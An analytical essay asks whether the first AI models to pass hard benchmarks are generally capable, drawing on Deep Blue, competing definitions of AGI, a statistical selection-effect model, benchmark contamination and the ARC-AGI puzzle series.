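# Are the first AI models to reach high benchmark scores generally capable?

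## Chess, and what counts as general capability

Chess was one of the first tests researchers used to judge progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them expected that a machine able to beat the best human players would be intelligent in a much wider sense. In 1997 a machine beat the world champion, but it could do almost nothing else. The question of whether success on a test shows wider ability now comes up with nearly every new AI system. Developers publish results on hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and office work, and forecasters often take a high score as a sign that AI with the full range of human abilities is close. Whether the first systems to reach such scores are generally capable is partly a question of evidence and partly a question of what "general" means.

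### What researchers expected of a chess machine

In a 1958 paper on computer chess, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) records that Simon had said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. In the same talk, he also said that the range of problems machines could handle would grow, "in a visible future", until it matched the range of the human mind.

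Muehlhauser suspects that the belief about chess fed the wider optimism, and cites a 1983 book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They recalled that young AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s explicitly held that a few general principles underlie all intelligent behaviour, and that researchers could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other problems. Feigenbaum and McCorduck added that somebody could have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and how many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

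Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that any program able to beat every human player would be more than a chess program. "They will be programs of general intelligence," he wrote in a passage quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, and such a program might turn down a game out of boredom and suggest talking about poetry instead. Newell, Shaw and Simon had made a claim about what researchers would learn while building a chess machine, whereas Hofstadter's claim was that the machine itself would have to be generally intelligent to win. People today similarly infer general capability from a high score on a hard exam.

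### What Deep Blue did, and what it could not do

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2 in February 1996. An improved version won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, fulfilling Simon's forecast thirty years late.

Deep Blue worked by search. From the position on the board it generated the legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on down a branching tree. It could not follow the branches to the end of the game. According to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, the mathematician Claude Shannon calculated that perfect play by brute force would require examining about 10^120 games. A machine that checked 200 million whole games every second would need some 5 × 10^111 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. So Deep Blue stopped at a certain depth and scored each position there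 with a formula that added up features such as the pieces left on each side and the safety of the king. Then it worked back up the tree, assuming that each side would always choose its best move. If a move allowed even one reply that won Deep Blue's queen, that reply set the move's value, however good the other lines looked.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by the machine's builders, attributes its success to several things, including a special chip for searching chess positions, several levels of parallel computing, deeper search along selected lines and a complex scoring formula. None of these has an obvious use outside games of this kind. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, compared the machine's 200 million positions a second with about two for a human player, and admired the champions for holding out so long. Kasparov came within a point of Deep Blue despite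 this gap, so he must have been choosing his moves in a different way. Although the two played at about the same strength, only Kasparov's methods were of much use outside chess.

After the first match, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, described how narrow Deep Blue was. He was describing the 1996 version, but the 1997 one was a stronger machine of the same type. He pointed out that Deep Blue could not talk about poetry, learn or abstract. It could not even answer a beginner's questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one. All it could produce, he said, was "a next move of extraordinary quality". A chess machine's failure to discuss poetry is not very surprising, but the bishop question is about chess, and any human player of even modest strength can answer it.

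Davis also thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, finding where the machine was weak and steering play there, which is the kind of abstraction that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is about. Fifteen months later the machine won the rematch, which showed that winning at chess did not require such abstraction. Davis had allowed for this, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more able to adapt than one who cannot. The rematch did not refute that claim, but it showed that a chess match is a poor test of the ability to adapt.

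### Benchmark, baseline, threshold, saturation

The terms researchers use for modern AI tests are easiest to explain with chess. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Chess fits this definition slightly loosely, because every game is different, but the rules and scoring never change. A human baseline is how well people do on the same tasks. Chess had an unusually good baseline because tournament players have numerical ratings. A program's results could place it among club players, masters or grandmasters long before any program was a match for Kasparov. A threshold is a score that somebody names in advance as meaningful, and everyone agreed that in chess it was beating the world champion in a match. Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so high that the benchmark can no longer be used to rank them. Once several programs could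 beat every human player, matches against people could no longer show which program was better.

Newer benchmarks can go from very hard to nearly solved in a couple of years. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions written by subject experts, in fields from topology and organic chemistry to linguistics and history. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, presented it as the last closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind that anyone would need. In early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model scored 74.2% with tools.

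"With tools" means that the model could use other software during the test, typically web search and a place to run code. These tools are part of the harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions during a test, and a better harness can raise a score without any change to the model. The starting score was also low partly by design. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on AI agents that uses the exam, describes the exam's questions as aimed at the boundary of what current systems could reliably solve. Even so, models covered most of the distance from 8% to 100% in under two years. At 74.2% the exam is not yet saturated, since a better model can still score higher. But the practical ceiling is below 100%, because some of the official answers in any collection of very hard questions will be wrong.

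The exam also lacks the clear threshold that chess had. No single person knows topology, organic chemistry and linguistics at expert level, so the natural human comparison is with a group of specialists, each answering in their own field. A model that beat every individual at these questions would have shown enormous academic knowledge and the skill to apply it to short problems with known answers, but not the ability to run a month-long project or remember a colleague's request two weeks later.

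### What "general" means

A lot of money depends on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined. In 2019 Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI to support work on AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at most work of economic value. Deni Ellis Béchard reports in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that the two companies agreed in October 2025 that an expert panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Less than a year later, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), OpenAI was saying that AGI may have arrived or be imminent with its model Astra.

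One way to define general capability is by breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper takes ten areas of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century of testing by studying which mental abilities vary together from person to person. It weights each area at 10% and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. A system that passes everything scores 100%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

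| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Both models are old and their total scores don't show how current models would do, but the pattern of their scores is still informative. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, the areas closest to what most benchmarks cover, but zero for storing new memories, which here means continuing to learn from recent experience. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, meaning that a model is expert at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder.

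A plain average may also overstate the general ability of a system with uneven scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that in people a severe deficit in one area usually seriously impairs overall functioning, and so treats general intelligence as adequacy across all areas together. It uses a family of averages in which an exponent, p, controls how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 still scores 57%. As p falls, weak areas count for more. At p = 0 the result is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the total zero. GPT-5 then scores zero on the same test results that gave it 57%.

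*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, finds a different gap in the breadth approach, which is that Hendrycks and colleagues do not settle whether performing well when prompted is enough. An employee who does excellent work but has to be told each step cannot do the job, despite having the abilities.

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules, as Deep Blue's builders did. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had, and built the ARC-AGI puzzles to test for it. Joscha Bach, an early proponent of AGI, makes a related complaint about today's models, telling Musser that a truly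 intelligent system would have read far less than they have and would learn much better. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares learning efficiency with five other definitions and prefers one based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. A practical objection to focusing on learning efficiency is that if a system can do most of the work in a laboratory, the people who worry about its effects will care little whether it needed a thousand examples or a trillion.

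Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes about using AI, judges an AI only by the work it can do. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as Mollick admits, most actual jobs, since computer work is only one part of them. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of such tasks, Mollick concluded that it "almost" met this standard.

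These definitions diverge because they mix depth, or how well a system does a given task, with breadth, or how many kinds of task it can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points to an earlier framework, "Levels of AGI", that kept the two separate. A pocket calculator, in an example from Musser, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were general but barely articulate. A single benchmark score measures depth on that benchmark's tasks, so evidence of breadth has to come from elsewhere.

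From here on, general capability means doing at least as well as skilled people on most cognitive tasks, including tasks the developers did not train the system to do. This standard is close to Mollick's level, higher than the well-educated adult used by Hendrycks and colleagues, and covers more than computer work. It includes untrained tasks because a system that can do only what it practised will fail when the work changes. That is part of Chollet's point, but the definition sets no limit on how much training the system may have had. It requires "most" tasks rather than all because skilled people have gaps too.

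Deep Blue fails every one of these definitions, but whether language models count as AGI depends heavily on which one is used. Someone who requires only breadth, at any level of performance, can say that AGI arrived years ago, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford said in 2023 that it was already here. By Mollick's definition, it has nearly arrived. By Bach's, today's models do not yet qualify. These people could disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they agreed about every test result.

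### The claim and its rival

The claim at issue is that the first system to reach a threshold on a hard benchmark usually lacks general capability, and falls short on tasks that a person with the same score would manage easily. Part of its score comes from test-specific skill, which raises its result on one test without improving its ability elsewhere. Nearly all of Deep Blue's chess performance came from test-specific skill.

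The rival claim is that high scores come from broad ability, so a system that does very well on one hard test will probably do well on most others. Agüera y Arcas gives Musser the best reason to believe this of language models. Their training goal, predicting the next word, sounds as narrow as chess, but text can be about anything, so a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world to predict it well. Language may therefore be what Agüera y Arcas calls an "AGI-complete" task, one that makes all the others possible once a system has mastered it. The obvious objection is that in humans other abilities are separate from language, since people who lose their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly divided in language models, and that the models can use other software where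 they are weak.

This is a good argument that language models are unlike Deep Blue. Claude Fable 5.2 can explain checkmate and discuss poetry, so such models are not helpless outside a single task, as a chess champion may be. The argument is weaker evidence of how capable they are. People can give a language model any request, but it may handle some like an expert and others like a careless beginner. We still don't know how large these gaps are in the first models to pass a given test, or whether they affect important tasks.

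### Moving the goalposts

Anyone who defends the narrow reading will be told that critics of AI move the goalposts. When a machine does something that everyone said needed intelligence, the critics decide that the task never needed it. Togelius (2020) mockingly lists such occasions in *A very short history of some times we solved AI*. In 1956 a program called Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. Deep Blue followed, then AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and then the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose entries are identical. Béchard adds that GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025, convincing judges in text conversations that it was human, and that this barely made the news.

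Togelius, an AI researcher, does not think the moving goalposts are much of a problem, because each success teaches us something about the task. Deep Blue's win showed that championship chess does not require general intelligence, which nobody had known before. The match was evidence about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Chess had looked like a valid test of intelligence because every strong player had been a human, who could also do the other things humans can do.

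This reply can be used to dismiss any success. If every pass counts as proof that the test was too easy, the critic's position no longer depends on what machines do. The reply holds for chess because the evidence of narrowness came from a separate test rather than from the match. The machine failed Davis's question about the bishop, which would have been a fair question before 1997 as well as after. A critic who dismisses GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test needs a similar list of things the model could not do, preferably one drawn up in advance.

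Companies can also move the goalposts closer. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the line between people and machines after each advance to keep them apart, while the leading AI companies now try to erase it. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" and wrote their definition partly to give the term a fixed, shared meaning. Togelius thinks general intelligence probably does not exist, even in people, who have a collection of strategies for the problems they meet in a world they largely built for themselves. That may well be right, but researchers can compare AI models with skilled people task by task without settling the question.

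## Why the first system to pass a test may be weaker elsewhere

Statistics gives us a reason to expect the first system past a threshold to be weaker elsewhere, even if nobody cheats and the test is good. The same thing happens whenever people pick the top performers on an imperfect measure.

### The selection effect

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team chosen by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, so this team would probably beat a random group of people, but it would lose to a team chosen for skill because many of its players would have little to offer except height. As Manheim and Garrabrant explain in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), anyone who selects by an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and what they want.

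A small model gives a feel for the size of the effect. Treat a system's score S as the sum of two parts, general ability G and test-specific skill T:

S = G + T

Say that G varies from system to system around the field's current average, m, with a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of spread), and that T varies around 0 with a variance of v. A large v means that skills useful only on this test account for much of the difference between high and low scores. If G and T are independent and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, then the average G among systems with a score of s is

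expected G = m + (s − m) / (1 + v)

The division by 1 + v comes from the scores' total variance, which is 1 + v, with G contributing 1. So on average G accounts for 1/(1 + v) of the gap between a system's score and the field's average, and T accounts for the rest.

Suppose that v = 1, so that general ability and test-specific skill matter equally, and that the threshold is 3. A system with no special skill at the test would need a G of 3 to reach it. At first the field's average is 0, and only about one system in sixty scores 3 or more. A system that scores exactly 3 then has an expected G of 0 + 3/2 = 1.5, and test-specific skill is expected to account for the other 1.5. Later the field's average rises to 2, and about one system in four scores 3 or more. A system that scores 3 then has an expected G of 2 + 1/2 = 2.5. Both systems score 3, but the earlier one's expected G is 1.5 below its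 score, compared with 0.5 for the later one.

Being first matters in the formula only because it happens while m is still low, when a system needs a large contribution from T to score 3.

If general ability across the field rises by one unit a year, a shortfall of 1.5 means that someone who took the first pass at face value would think the field was about eighteen months further ahead than it was. These figures are averages, and some early systems will be better. But in the model, the chance that the early system has a G of 3 or more is under 2%, compared with about 24% for the later one.

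People who design exams have long known this formula. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) gives a version that goes back to work by Kelley in 1947. It estimates an examinee's true ability by moving the score towards the group's average, and moves it further when the test is less reliable. Brennan points out that an examinee therefore has a different estimate for each group they belong to. The same problem arises in AI, where an analyst could compare a new model from a leading company with every model released that year or only with the other leading models. These groups have different averages, so the same score leads to different estimates of G.

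Much of the error in a person's exam result is luck on the day, which a second sitting would reduce. But T is a lasting feature of an AI system, so running the same test again will produce much the same inflated score.

Using different tests does reduce the shortfall. Suppose a system averages 3 over nine tests, with an independent T on each. High and low values of T will partly cancel, so the variance of the average T falls from 1 to 1/9. With m = 0, the expected G is then 3/(1 + 1/9) = 2.7, compared with 1.5 for a single test. Such a system is also much rarer, about one in 450, so the first one will probably appear later, when m is higher and the shortfall is even smaller.

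### Where the model breaks

The numbers above are invented, and the model is only an illustration. Two of its assumptions are especially doubtful.

One is the normal distribution, which makes extreme values of T very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same set-up, in which a measure equals a goal plus an independent discrepancy. When the discrepancy is normal, the measure stays useful for a long time, because its correlation with the goal among the top scorers fades very slowly as selection gets stricter. But if the discrepancy follows a power law, in which extreme values are far more common, and has a thicker tail than the goal, a higher score among the top scorers can go with less of the goal. They calculate that in such cases, even if the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more strictly than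 roughly the top half can be counterproductive.

Deep Blue had an extreme T, and the formula is much too generous for systems like that. It is probably more accurate for language models, which developers train on a huge range of text, although a company can still put enormous effort into one kind of problem.

The link between score and ability may also change at the extremes, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as a separate problem from selection. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk. A coach who had only watched players up to 2.1 metres tall could not have learned from them that height eventually stops being an advantage.

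The other doubtful assumption is that T is independent across tests. Developers train for whole families of tests, and a skill such as answering multiple-choice questions raises scores on every test that uses them. If half the variance of T comes from skills that help on all nine tests, that half remains after averaging, which removes most of the rest, and the expected G drops from 2.7 to 1.9.

There is some evidence that tests share T in this way. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. One analysis covered tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (turning down harmful requests), and looked at what predicted that two tests would rank the models similarly. Having the same answer format was about twice as strong a predictor as being meant to measure the same thing. For example,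 a multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-form refusal tests. So a model that does well on nine multiple-choice exams has passed the equivalent of fewer than nine independent tests.

### Training aimed at the test

In the model, T varies by chance, but in practice developers also raise it, sometimes unintentionally. In 1975, writing about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Benchmarks are targets because high scores bring AI companies customers and investment.

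A company can exploit the selection effect without training on the test. Suppose it makes ten variants of a model, all with the same G, and publishes only the best score. If v = 1 and the variants' T values are independent, the best variant's expected T is about 1.5, which is half of the score needed to pass. Variants of one model would differ less than that, but the published score would still be biased upward. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues of Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. The study found that some companies had privately tested many variants there and published only the best result. Meta seems to have gone further with its Llama 4 models in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying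 that the team used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit".

Branford and Kraft also criticise the arrangements behind FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI used to demonstrate its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problems to be written, but neither it nor Epoch AI, which produced them, disclosed this until o3 was announced. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Readers of the o3 results did not know about the promise, though none of this shows that OpenAI broke it.

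Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can occur even when a developer tries to avoid it. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. A developer can delete exact copies from the data, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because the data may still contain paraphrases, solution fragments, discussions of the problems and artificial examples that resemble them.

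*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) tested the effect of such near-copies by training models on items that were worded differently from some of a benchmark's questions but posed the same task or supplied the key insight. The models often did better on both those questions and the benchmark's other questions, but mostly no better on related benchmarks. This is almost a direct observation of T, since the training raised scores on one test but did little for the wider skill the test was supposed to measure. The researchers also searched the public training data of Olmo 3 and found material so close to major reasoning tests that it amounted to extra samples from them.

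It is hard to know how much contamination has affected any particular score. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 contamination studies, which concluded that no detection method is reliable in all circumstances. But they also describe an experiment whose result is hard to explain without contamination. Researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, and some commercial models could guess what it was. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason to abandon a programming benchmark that OpenAI had published eighteen months earlier.

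If contamination is hard to rule out, benchmark scores are weaker evidence of artificial general intelligence than they look, but they are still evidence. Contamination also cannot explain a correct answer to a question that nobody had answered before. Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, therefore go too far when they treat contamination as a reason to reject benchmark evidence for it.

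A developer who removed every trace of a test from the training data would still face a slower version of the problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, notes that researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on popular tests and drop the ones that do not. After a few years, the field's methods suit those tests unusually well, though no researcher has done anything wrong.

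### Tests that work for people

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity for tests of qualities, such as personality, that nobody can measure directly. A test's validity depends on who takes it as well as on its questions, so an exam, like chess, can be a good guide to ability in people but a poor one in machines.

The bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise, is an easily measured stand-in for the ability to practise law. It does not test how they deal with clients or handle cases that last for months. It still works reasonably well for people, because someone who has learned enough law to pass with an ordinary human memory can nearly always remember what a client said last week, and can usually tell when a problem is beyond them. When GPT-4 passed the exam in 2023, it had been trained on far more legal text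 than any student reads, but it had no lasting memory of its conversations and sometimes made up facts, so the exam turned out to be much easier for a machine than practising law.

Bean and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics. The AIME, an American school competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A student who can solve these problems could also solve them with awkward numbers, given a calculator or more time. Language models of the time struggled with arithmetic on large numbers, so a high AIME score did not show that they could do the same. Human exams also rarely ask the same question in several wordings, because a person who understands it can usually answer all of them. Models, however, can be sensitive to small changes in wording.

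Many benchmarks inherit assumptions like these. In the review, 38.2% of benchmarks used human exams or other existing sources. Most papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. The review covers papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out newer tests and those that companies release on their own. Some of these are certainly better, but companies have less reason than academics to publish doubts about a test on which their own model has just done well.

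A system can also pass a milestone in a way that the people who set it did not anticipate. If the milestone for machine writing is getting a book published, a program called Racter passed it in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. The book is a short collection of stories, poems and aphorisms, with sentences such as "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow." Its main attraction was that a computer had written it, and a publisher would be very unlikely to take it from a human author. A person who publishes a book has usually kept a long piece of work coherent from beginning to end, which Racter had not done.

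Solutions that meet a test's wording but miss its purpose are a particular risk with the first system to pass. If a hundred teams are competing to be first, the winner may well be the one that finds the easiest method the rules allow. Later systems are more likely to pass in the way the test's designers expected, because by then machines are capable of it.

### Tasks that are short and easy to mark

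Most benchmarks consist of tasks that take a model a few minutes and have answers a computer can check. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching, which compares the model's answer with a stored one, for at least some of their marking. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One obvious reason is that a program can mark ten thousand short answers in seconds, whereas a team of experts would need months to judge ten thousand business plans.

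Desai and colleagues faced the same constraint when studying the validity of benchmarks. They left out every test that needed human markers or more than a single exchange with the model, and still used about 1,050 hours on specialised AI chips. They could therefore measure how short, automatically marked tests relate to each other, but not how such tests relate to long projects or to work that only a person can judge.

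The choice of tasks matters more because models are not equally good at everything. Tasks that are easy to mark are also easy to train on. A developer can give a model millions of problems with known answers, have a program check each attempt, and reinforce whatever led to the right ones. This works for competition mathematics, but it is much harder to do for hiring decisions, where the result may not be clear for a year and nobody will ever know how the other candidate would have done. So the abilities that benchmarks measure most easily are also the ones that developers can improve fastest, and a model may pass many such tests long before it can do the rest of a job. This advantage is part of T, and because many tests share it, averaging their scores will not remove it.

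Luck may also partly explain why one model narrowly passes a test first when several are close to the threshold. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

### If test-specific skill is small

Someone who thinks high scores come from broad ability can accept the algebra but argue that v is small. If nearly all the variation in scores comes from G, the first system to pass owes little of its lead to T and is about as able as it looks. The table shows how much the results depend on v. The delays assume, as before, that the threshold is 3 and general ability rises by one unit a year.

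| v | Expected G, first pass (m = 0) | Delay | Expected G, later pass (m = 2) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3 months | 2.9 | 1 month |
| 1 | 1.5 | 18 months | 2.5 | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.75 | 27 months | 2.25 | 9 months |

A forecaster could ignore this problem if v were 0.1, but if v were 3, the first pass would come more than two years before the general capability it seems to indicate.

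This is a good reply, and some evidence supports it. Desai and colleagues found that a reasoning test and a knowledge test often rank models about as similarly as two reasoning tests do. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. One BBQ-style question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model may get this wrong through prejudice or through poor reasoning. BBQ may well be a bad test of bias because it measures too much general ability, which is the opposite of what the narrow reading would predict.

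However, agreement between tests is not quite the same as a small v. Two tests can agree because both measure G or because they share T, and the strong effect of answer format suggests that shared T is part of the explanation. The wide range of model sizes also makes tests agree. The open models in the study had from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and almost any test will put the largest of these above the smallest. The systems that might pass a threshold first are much closer in general ability, so T could determine which of them does so even if it hardly matters across the whole range.

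The value of v probably varies between tests. It must have been huge for chess, and it may be small for a test that developers have never seen, with tasks unlike the ones they train on. The practical way to estimate v for a given benchmark is to try the first systems that pass it on other tasks, including some with a different format and no answer key.

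## ARC-AGI: puzzles built to measure general ability

ARC-AGI is a series of three tests meant to be very hard to pass without some general ability. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at picking up new skills, published the first in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started in 2024, has since released two more. If a system is among the first to do well on one version, researchers can check how narrow its ability is by testing it on the next, which its developers could not have prepared for.

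### Skill that developers can buy

Developers can make a machine good at chess without giving it any general ability to learn. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) calls this "buying" skill. People, however, have to learn chess, so playing it well is evidence that they could have learned many other things. Chollet concluded that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn a wide range of new tasks.

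The paper's formal definition compares what a system achieves with what it had to start from. Without the weighting terms, it is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it had from the start, and experience is the relevant practice it has had since. If two systems solve the same unfamiliar problems but one needed a thousand times as much practice, that one is much less intelligent by this measure.

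Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so Chollet designed a test that tries to keep the denominator constant. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that small children have, such as that objects persist and that some things are inside others. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on earlier ones should not help much. The design's weak point is that the score is the percentage of puzzles solved, with no adjustment for practice. If developers find a useful way for a system to practise, it can gain skill at ARC-AGI that way too.

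### Three versions

In one puzzle from the first version's public training set, the example input grids show green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. The output grids are the same except that the black cells inside the loops are yellow. The solver studies a few of these pairs, then gets a new grid of green lines and has to produce the output grid with every cell correct. Most people see the rule within seconds. A loop with a gap in it stays black inside, so a solver who has only noticed that yellow appears near green will get the puzzle wrong.

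The second version, ARC-AGI-2, keeps the coloured grids but combines several rules in one puzzle, or uses shapes as symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. The third, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small video games without instructions. The human times in this table come from the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
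| Launch | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Find one rule from examples | Find several interacting rules | Learn a game by playing it |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes, up to about 20 |
| Early AI score | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | About 3% (o3, 2025) | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) |
| A later high score | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

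The first version lasted about five years, the second a little over one and the third less than six months.

### o3 and the second version

For years language models did worse on these puzzles than simple programs. In 2020 the winner of the first ARC competition solved about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. GPT-3 scored 0% that year, and GPT-4o, a far larger and better model, had reached only 5% by 2024.

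Then OpenAI tested o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained the model on the public puzzles, but ARC Prize scored it on unpublished ones. The competition's grand prize required a score of 85%, but o3 could not win it because entries had to run offline on cheap hardware.

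Three months later the second version came out, and o3 scored about 3% on it. ARC Prize's *Results* lists two models from August 2026 that also scored 87.5% on the first version but did much better on the second. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 67.1%.

The selection model predicts this pattern, in which the first system to reach a score does worst elsewhere, but some of the gap has other explanations. OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one the Foundation had first tested, so the 87.5% and the 3% may come from slightly different systems. The developers of the later models also had more than a year to practise on the second version's public puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, describes each version as a response to limitations that progress on the previous one revealed, so a new version is likely to test the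 current leading models where they are weakest.

By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on the second version. The Foundation believes that practice on similar puzzles explains part of the rise, whether or not the companies intended it. Its paper describes how this could work. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of invented puzzles, few of the real ones will differ much from those the model has already seen.

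As evidence, the paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 during a test. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the Foundation's instructions did not mention ARC-AGI or say which number stood for which colour. Gemini 3 still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI uses. This shows that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material, but it does not show how many of its correct answers depended on that material.

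The Foundation says the first two versions of ARC-AGI detected the arrival of models that could reason about unfamiliar problems, an advance that soon made AI programming tools widely useful. I think this is fair to o3. It scored 3% on slightly harder puzzles, so it was far from generally capable, but its result on the first version was an early sign of that advance.

### Small networks that only solve puzzles

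Programs that do nothing but solve ARC puzzles are the clearest evidence that a narrow system can score well. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network that solved 44% of the first version's public evaluation puzzles. Training it from scratch and running it took an hour and a half on one graphics card. It was trained on about a thousand puzzles, plus copies with the colours swapped or the grids turned and flipped, but not on ordinary text.

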